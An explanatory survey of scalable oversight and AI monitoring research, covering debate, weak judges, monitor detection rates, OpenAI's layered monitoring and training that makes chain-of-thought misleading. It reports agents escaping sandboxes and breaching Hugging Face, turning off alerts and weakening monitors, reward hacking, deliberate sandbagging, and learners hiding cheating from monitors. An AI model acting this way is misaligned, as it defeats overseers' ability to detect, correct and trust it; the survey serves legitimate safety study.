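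One method was also tried at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the learner. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has tried the 0.97 method at that scale. One failed attempt isn't much evidence against the approach, though the researchers say the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they had been given.

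The agents also had the advantage of a scoring server that held the correct labels, which a real overseer would lack. On a task that nobody can label, a developer couldn't measure the ceiling, and so couldn't tell a method that recovers 97% of the gap from one that recovers 23%.

### Debate

A weak judge may do better if a second strong model points out flaws in the first one's answer. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The debaters point out flaws for the judge, as critics do for human reviewers, but they also compete with each other.

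Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the passage that the questions were about, and that it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. A study led by Kenton the same year found weaker and more mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. So part of the early success may have come from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

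*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that could see everything. In a debate, one model proposes and defends an answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees. The paper compares this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer and no critic replies. The last column gives the change in the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers so that a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

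| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
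| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, yet debate helped only one of them. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did far less checking once a critic was involved. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together.

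Where debate helped, it cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its false-negative rate about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. For judging finished answers, one independent critique therefore gets the same result with much less computation.

Human judges may respond differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question had two options, and by design about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% when a single adviser argued for one answer. Debate clearly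 helped, although 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These judges knew far more at the start than the people did, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Panels helped people too, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel significantly improved the AI judges. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up an initially right answer more often than they corrected an initially wrong one.

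### Debate as a training reward

The studies above used debate to judge answers from models that weren't learning from the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics. The learner was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The learner wrote a solution in some rollouts and criticised one in others. The judge read each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

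Without a critic, the learner soon began to exploit the judge by adding remarks to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than peak accuracy, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

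| | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving problems itself | 66.7% |
| Learner trained with the judge alone | 72.6% |
| Learner trained with debate | 74.7% |
| Learner trained on correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton's group report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but their baseline is the accuracy of the learner trained with the judge alone ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)). Burns uses the supervisor's own accuracy as the baseline. By that definition, debate recovered 76% of the gap and the judge alone recovered 56%. A weak judge can evidently train a learner to perform well above the judge's own level before the learner starts to exploit it.

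Debate reached a somewhat higher accuracy that was much more durable, but training took longer to get there. Half of each batch trained the critic instead of the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

The critic gives the learner a second way to exploit the judge, because it earns more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge favoured, until it won on almost every problem. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also cut short explanations that the judge might have needed. The critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, since it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to a hacked judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They also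 describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which raised accuracy but produced a critic that fooled the judge with spurious objections.

A third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, made no difference with the normal judge, but it improved accuracy when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. Replacing the trained critic with a fixed one worked no better than having no critic, presumably because the solver could learn what a fixed critic overlooks. In Elasky's result, by contrast, an untrained critic was enough to improve the labels on finished answers.

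Mathematics is also a favourable test for debate, since every question has a right answer. The judge and the learner came from the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots that no critic from that family would point out.

### Solutions that a weak verifier can follow

The learner can make the supervisor's job easier. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues applied this to language models in 2024, training the provers over several rounds. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games optimise for clear reasoning, not directly for true conclusions.

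Training a model to be both correct and clear can reduce its accuracy. Suppose a prover can use a sophisticated method that is right 90% of the time, but the verifier can follow only 70% of the correct solutions. A plainer method is right 80% of the time, and the verifier can follow 95% of its correct solutions. If the prover gets a reward of 1 for each correct solution the verifier accepts, and nothing otherwise, the average reward is 0.63 for the first method and 0.76 for the second. Training will favour the plainer method, and accuracy will drop by 10 percentage points. A user who has to rely on the verifier is still better off, with 76 usable answers out of 100 instead of 63, but a user who could trust the prover without the verifier would be worse off.

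### As the learner pulls further ahead

All these methods become less reliable as the gap in ability between the two models widens. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. They used four games: the party game Mafia, debate, finding back doors in code, and a wargame. Elasky and colleagues report that debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at any given gap, but that in every game the chance fell as the model being overseen grew stronger.

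One response to a large gap in ability is to use a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, as Burns's group did with chess. The chance that the chain fails grows with each step. If each of four steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 66% chance.

Zhou's experiments show the same decline in a single verifier, Qwen2.5-72B. As mentioned earlier, it caught 68% of the wrong answers in one case and 17% in the other; the first were mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and the second were by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the difference wasn't just due to the stronger model's errors coming from harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case,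 and reasoned consistently from it to a wrong answer.

Suppose this verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model. Its Youden's J is then 0.63 on the weak model's solutions and 0.12 on the strong model's. If the weak model is right half the time and the strong model 80% of the time, discarding the solutions the verifier rejects raises the share that are correct from 50% to 75% for the weak model, but only from 80% to 82% for the strong one. Under the simple model of random errors, a learner would still improve with a J of 0.12, though very slowly. But confident, well-organised mistakes are hardly random, and a learner could come to make more of them.

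A better verifier may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that when strong models wrote the solutions, verification by GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than verification by Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. Verification helped weaker models far more. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B initially scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B, and filtering both models' solutions with GPT-4o reduced the difference to 2.5 points.

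## How well do AI monitors catch misbehaviour in working systems?

Monitored agents often have access to code, files and a network, so misbehaviour that a monitor misses can do real damage. Misbehaviour is also much rarer than wrong answers. In tests, the best monitors catch most bad transcripts (records of what an agent read, wrote and did) while falsely flagging one in 20 harmless ones. If one transcript in a thousand is bad, such a monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for every bad transcript it catches.

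### OpenAI's monitoring system

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review sessions after they ended. It read the agents' reasoning and tool use, such as the commands they ran, and passed suspicious cases to people. A review after the session can lead to a fix, but it can't stop misbehaviour during the session.

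In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those tests, so the first problem was a lack of monitoring rather than inaccurate monitoring.

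OpenAI tightened its rules in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

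On 29 October, OpenAI described an expanded system in a post called *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The system runs light checks first and more intensive ones later. The table combines the accounts in Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it reads | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | First, except on the largest reinforcement learning runs and internal coding work, which go straight to the reviewer |
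| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | On traffic the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest; on training runs and coding work, after every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code to check evidence | When the reviewer flags something |
| Automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs and other records | On sensitive work, before deciding whether to alert a person |
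| Human responders | The alert and its evidence | When an alert may need intervention |

The probes are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it produces text. OpenAI set them to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, which also causes more false alarms. OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so the reviewer also gets a random sample of the traffic they don't flag. The investigating agents are divided into security investigators, which look for incidents that need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying.

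For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also covers all internal coding traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI is moving towards reviewer checks at least every 30 minutes on training runs and coding work. If the August limits still apply, misbehaviour that begins just after a check could continue for 90 minutes before staff had to pause it, with 30 minutes until the next check, 30 until the alert and 30 while people decide. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a central control that cuts off further output within 35 seconds of an order.

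### The replay and the September alert

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, an alert at that point would have given the team more than 30 hours to intervene before the agents breached Hugging Face.

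This is OpenAI's own result, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. A replay is also easier than a live test. OpenAI expanded its monitors after the incident, so it already knew what kind of behaviour they had to catch, and the recorded agents couldn't react to an intervention. The replay also doesn't show how quickly staff would have noticed this alert among many others.

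In the September incident, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get out of an environment that should have been offline. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. According to IT之家, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

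That is better evidence than the replay, but it is one self-reported case. Neither result gives a false-alarm rate, and we can't tell from the incidents the monitors caught how many they missed. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reported that agents had since weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that OpenAI planned stricter safety requirements in response.

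### Tests on labelled transcripts

Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires transcripts with trusted labels. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled a dataset called MALT for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, including 1,014 harmless ones.

The tests focus on reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). METR found 103 cases in which models cheated without being told to. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning.

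Each monitor reads a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR compared monitors at a 5% false-alarm rate because its staff could check roughly that many false alarms by hand during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran these tests a year later. They used two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged and added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. On the METR transcripts, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary of the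 study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging.

GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so a newer model can't explain the rise from 87% to 98%. Part of the difference may be chance, because a result of 87% on 103 examples has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The two tests may also have used different transcripts, because METR released only about two thirds of its dataset publicly.

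The results for sandbagging hardly changed, and METR's earlier experiments suggest why. Hiding an agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to how well it caught reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect. An agent that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code, whereas deliberately poor work can look exactly like an honest failure. METR warns that sandbagging may not be detectable from any single transcript.

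Real misbehaviour may be harder to catch than these figures suggest. METR found its natural cases partly through suspicious scores and keywords, so the dataset probably lacks cases that left no such trace. Many of the prompted examples are also obvious. But METR spent little effort improving the monitors' prompts, so better monitors should be possible.

Monitors also make surprising mistakes. In one transcript, an agent altered the clock that timed its program. The model o4-mini gave it a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. In Hall and Thompson's study, by contrast, every monitor caught an agent that had rewritten the grading function to pass everything. Two models they wanted to test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, so a developer can't assume that the strongest available model will agree to review them.

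### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose a system produces 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. A monitor that catches 98% of bad transcripts and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 98 bad transcripts and 4,995 harmless ones, so only 1.9% of flagged transcripts will contain misbehaviour. That share depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. The same arithmetic applies to answers that a critic accepts.

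| Bad transcripts in 100,000 | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 100 | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing the alerts in the third row would take about 850 hours and find 98 cases. OpenTools' summary of the audit study gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At the rates used here, that ratio would occur if about one transcript in 30 were bad, and misbehaviour in a working system may be far rarer.

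The developer could require a higher suspicion score before raising an alert. But if one transcript in a thousand is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alerts to be real. That is a fiftieth of the rate in these tests, and the monitor would still have to catch as many bad transcripts as before. METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves little room for adjusting the threshold.

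Confirming a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% would also take more data. A monitor with that rate would raise about one false alarm on MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts. Even if it raised none, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't suitable where a developer must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That second use depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. The estimate is

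$$\hat\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{d - f}$$

where d is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags and f the share of harmless ones, so the denominator is the monitor's Youden's J. In the example, the monitor flags 5.093% of transcripts, which gives (5.093 − 5)/93, or 0.1%, as it should. But if the true false-alarm rate is 5.1% and the developer assumes 5%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%. When 10% of transcripts are bad, the same mistake moves the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. So the method works well for common behaviour, while for rare behaviour someone still has to read a sample of the alerts.

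### What a second layer changes

Suppose a second reviewer examines only the flagged transcripts, confirming 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless ones, and a third reviewer then does the same with the transcripts the second one confirmed.

| After | Bad transcripts still flagged | Harmless transcripts still flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
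| Second layer | 88 | 250 | 26% |
| Third layer | 79 | 12 | 86% |

People now have about 90 transcripts to read instead of 5,093. The second layer reads only a twentieth of the traffic, so it can use almost 20 times as much computation per transcript as the first layer while using the same total amount.

But every layer misses some real cases. The first missed 2 of the 100 bad transcripts, and the three together missed 21. Later layers can't recover a case that an earlier one missed, so it makes sense for the first layer to flag too much, as OpenAI's probes do.

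The calculation also assumes that the layers make independent mistakes. Harmless transcripts that the first monitor flagged are likely to be confusing ones, such as an authorised security test that looks like an attack. If the second layer wrongly confirms 40% of them instead of 5%, 1,998 false alarms remain and only 4% of the alerts are real. Models often make the same errors, as Kohli's panel of nine judges did, so a second model reading the same text may remove fewer false alarms than its test results suggest. Network logs can help more because they are separate evidence, and may show that an agent never reached the outside server that its transcript discusses.

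### AI reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation

After the July attack, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI closely reviewing the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used to coordinate.

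At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents. OpenAI supplied the computing credits for this, worth roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson say OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

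That comes to about $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board. At that price, reviewing the 5,093 alerts in the earlier example would cost about $1.6 million. Most transcripts are much shorter and would cost less, but a developer still can't investigate every alert this thoroughly.

The results still weren't dependable. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Semafor reports that one analysis agent failed to clearly identify the use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board the attacking agents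 were using to coordinate.

This bias could also affect routine monitoring. OpenAI's reviewer model sees the same context the agent had when it acted. This helps the reviewer judge whether an action made sense, but may also make the agent's justification more convincing.

Wijk and colleagues found no case of their analysis agents lying, but couldn't rule it out. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible without AI in the time they had.

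The researchers could check some things by sampling. For example, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Checks like this take little work and don't depend on a model's summary of what matters.

A small amount of human reading can also find what automated review misses. In an Anthropic experiment with three saboteur models, the automated auditor identified only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for concerning behaviour. The scores helped narrow the search, even though they weren't enough to identify the saboteurs.

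### From alerts to fixes

An alert can stop one incident, but developers also want to prevent later ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company uses flags from its monitors. During reinforcement learning, staff track how often flags appear, investigate what might be causing them, and decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. When they find a way that a model fails, they often turn it into a fixed test for later models.

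The right fix for misbehaviour depends on its cause. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of concerning behaviour. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to get a citation. The developer could block such uploads, train the model to ask first, or change a task that rewards a citation however the agent gets it. Blocking uploads is quickest, but it leaves the model just as willing to act without permission in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, warns that repeatedly patching marginal issues without finding the underlying problem is like "sitting on a time bomb". Another problem is that training against the monitor's verdicts can change how reliable those verdicts are.

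Developers who rely on a monitor's alerts to find and fix misbehaviour won't see any kind that the monitor never flags. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad transcripts are of a familiar kind, which the monitor catches 98% of the time, and 20 are of a kind it always misses. The developer studies the alerts and finds a fix that eliminates nine tenths of the familiar cases. Real alerts fall from 78 to 8, an apparent improvement of 90%. Actual misbehaviour has fallen only from 100 cases to 28, and 20 of those are of the kind the monitor misses. A fixed test built from the alerts would leave out that kind too.

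OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements depend on what its monitors can detect. The random 5% sample is one safeguard. If the probes always miss a certain kind of behaviour and it occurs in 20 transcripts, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches the reviewer model. With 100 such transcripts, the chance is over 99%. But the reviewer and the layers after it still have to recognise the behaviour.

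Other methods can find problems that all the layers miss. OpenAI uses auditing agents that change tasks and environments to try to provoke misbehaviour. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes using a model to look for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, even when the users hadn't noticed. This can reveal failures that nobody had thought to define beforehand, but it works only when there is a user to react.

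A second method of finding cases also helps estimate how much the monitor misses. If it finds 30 bad transcripts and the monitor had flagged 24 of them, the monitor's estimated catch rate is 80%. That estimate is too high if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, and it doesn't cover behaviour that neither can detect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as one of several protections. Since the July attack, the company has trained its most advanced models without live internet access, a restriction that doesn't depend on a monitor recognising what a model is doing.

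## Does a monitor stay reliable when its verdicts are used for training?

If a monitor catches an agent cheating, the developer can train the agent with a penalty for every alarm. Alarms then become rarer, either because the agent has stopped cheating or because it still cheats but no longer shows the signs the monitor recognised.

Suppose a learner cheats in 200 of 1,000 rollouts, and the monitor catches 90% of these cheats with no false alarms. After training with the penalty, alarms fall from 180 to 18. The table shows the starting point in the top left and three ways to reach 18 alarms.

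| | Signs unchanged | Signs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour unchanged | 200 cheats, 180 alarms | 200 cheats, 18 alarms |
| Behaviour changed | 20 cheats, 18 alarms | 100 cheats, 18 alarms |

The formula for estimating the rate of misbehaviour from the share of flagged transcripts assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of cheats, so it gives 2% in all three cases. In the right-hand column, the monitor now catches 9% or 18% of cheats, and the true rates of cheating are 20% and 10% respectively.

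Training can change the signs of cheating without stopping the cheating, because the reward favours cheats that the monitor misses. Suppose a rollout earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if the monitor raises an alarm. On a hard problem, a group of four might contain two honest failures and two cheats that pass the tests, one of which the monitor catches. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so under GRPO the missed cheat gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. An honest success would also earn 1, but the learner may not be able to produce one. The learner can then exploit the monitor's misses, as it can exploit the errors of any other supervisor in training.

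### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may detect intentions that the model's actions alone don't always show. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

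The best-known evidence that a monitor's reliability is fragile under training is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025). Baker and colleagues found that access to the learner's reasoning substantially improved monitoring. They then put the monitor's verdict into the reward, penalising reasoning that showed a plan to reward hack. As Cundy and Gleave (2025) explain in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Baker's group used the true record of hacking only to evaluate the learner. That record showed that the learner could keep hacking while its reasoning began to look harmless.

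In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tracked a smaller model's behaviour over the course of training. The learner wrote short Python programs and could see two of the three tests for each one, so it could cheat by writing code that passed only those two. A second copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model read the learner's reasoning and penalised apparent cheating. For about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, the learner actually cheated less. Then it learned to mislead the monitor and went back to cheating.

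A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), examines a learner that had gone through this kind of training. It cheated in 86.3% of rollouts. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of everything else, so its Youden's J was slightly below zero. In 1,000 rollouts, the learner would cheat 863 times and the monitor would raise about 16 alarms, 4 of them false. The researchers chose this learner because it cheated often and hid it well, so it is a severe case and doesn't show how bad the problem usually is.

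### One score, two outcomes

Even a single training recipe can produce both results. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on similar programming problems with one visible test. Cheating mostly meant writing the expected result straight into the program, which takes little reasoning. Their monitors therefore measured how early in its reasoning the learner settled on its final answer, and the reward penalised settling early. One version of the monitor checked five points in the reasoning and the other checked one. They ran each version three times, changing only the random seed.

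| Monitor in the reward | Median monitor score at the end | Programs that passed only the visible test | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Five points, run 1 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five points, run 2 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five points, run 3 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One point, run 1 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One point, run 2 | 0 | 13% | 31% |
| One point, run 3 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

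The median score was zero in all six monitored runs, whether the learner cheated in 9% of its programs or 94%. The mean was no better as an indicator of cheating, and with the one-point monitor it was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

A low score was easy to reach here because the penalty only compared rollouts within a group, so a group whose rollouts all settled late received no penalty. Three runs per monitor are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and the better runs might have deteriorated after step 120. But the runs are enough to show that the score could not be used to distinguish success from failure.

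A third monitor, a probe of the learner's internal activity, passed the same accuracy test as the others before training. It failed during training because the software read it at a different position in the text, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three learners trained with it ended up cheating more than 95% of the time. A developer who saw only the score might have concluded that the learners were behaving well.

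### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI's stated practice is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that set its reward. In 2026 it disclosed that some graders had seen the reasoning anyway. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found the mistake after building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts.

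OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can read a model stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose, and the properties it tested didn't change substantially. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

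Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said the evidence removed 80% of the concern that the accident had raised about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour. If a model mentioned harmful goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and the grader penalised only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goals without giving them up. Neither the grader comparison nor the monitoring measure would necessarily show a change. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at about 3%.

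The affected share would be tiny in that case. The review gives it as 1.5 rollouts in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The reviewer argues that leading companies train at such a large scale that even a tiny share could exceed the amount used in nearly all published research on the subject. The corrected figure weakens that argument, but it's hard to say by how much because OpenAI doesn't publish the scale of its training.

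The reviewer also had to take some of OpenAI's claims on trust. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it still didn't share all of its evidence. The reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake that affected a larger share of training. Graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

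Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that a penalty on outputs alone can also make reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case the reward reinforces both. In two of the tasks Anwar and colleagues tried, the monitor became much less accurate even when the reward came only from a flawed checker, not the monitor.

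### GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes there will struggle to hide anything. GPT-6 Astra has much better control. According to its OpenAI system card, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

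The system card also reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI's researchers say that monitors still work reliably if they read both its reasoning and its actions, as the company's own monitors do. The main exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. When told to do this without being noticed, Astra hid it well enough that OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch a model that tried it without being told to.

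OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra being more capable, including being able to solve more problems without writing anything down. It is still investigating, but says that neither direct training pressure on the reasoning nor a change in the model's design was the main cause. If this explanation is right, a monitor can become less reliable even when no one trains against it. In August OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring reasoning, although it expects this method to become less dependable if the trend continues.

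### When the learner becomes honest

Training against a detector can also work. Cundy and Gleave studied when it does, using about 65,000 pairs of chatbot replies, each with one truthful reply and one lie. They trained a lie detector on the internal activity of a Llama model, using true labels for 5% of the pairs. For the rest, they simulated a reviewer who valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful reply at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and so tended to prefer the lie unless the detector caught it. They then trained the learner on the resulting preferences.

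| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

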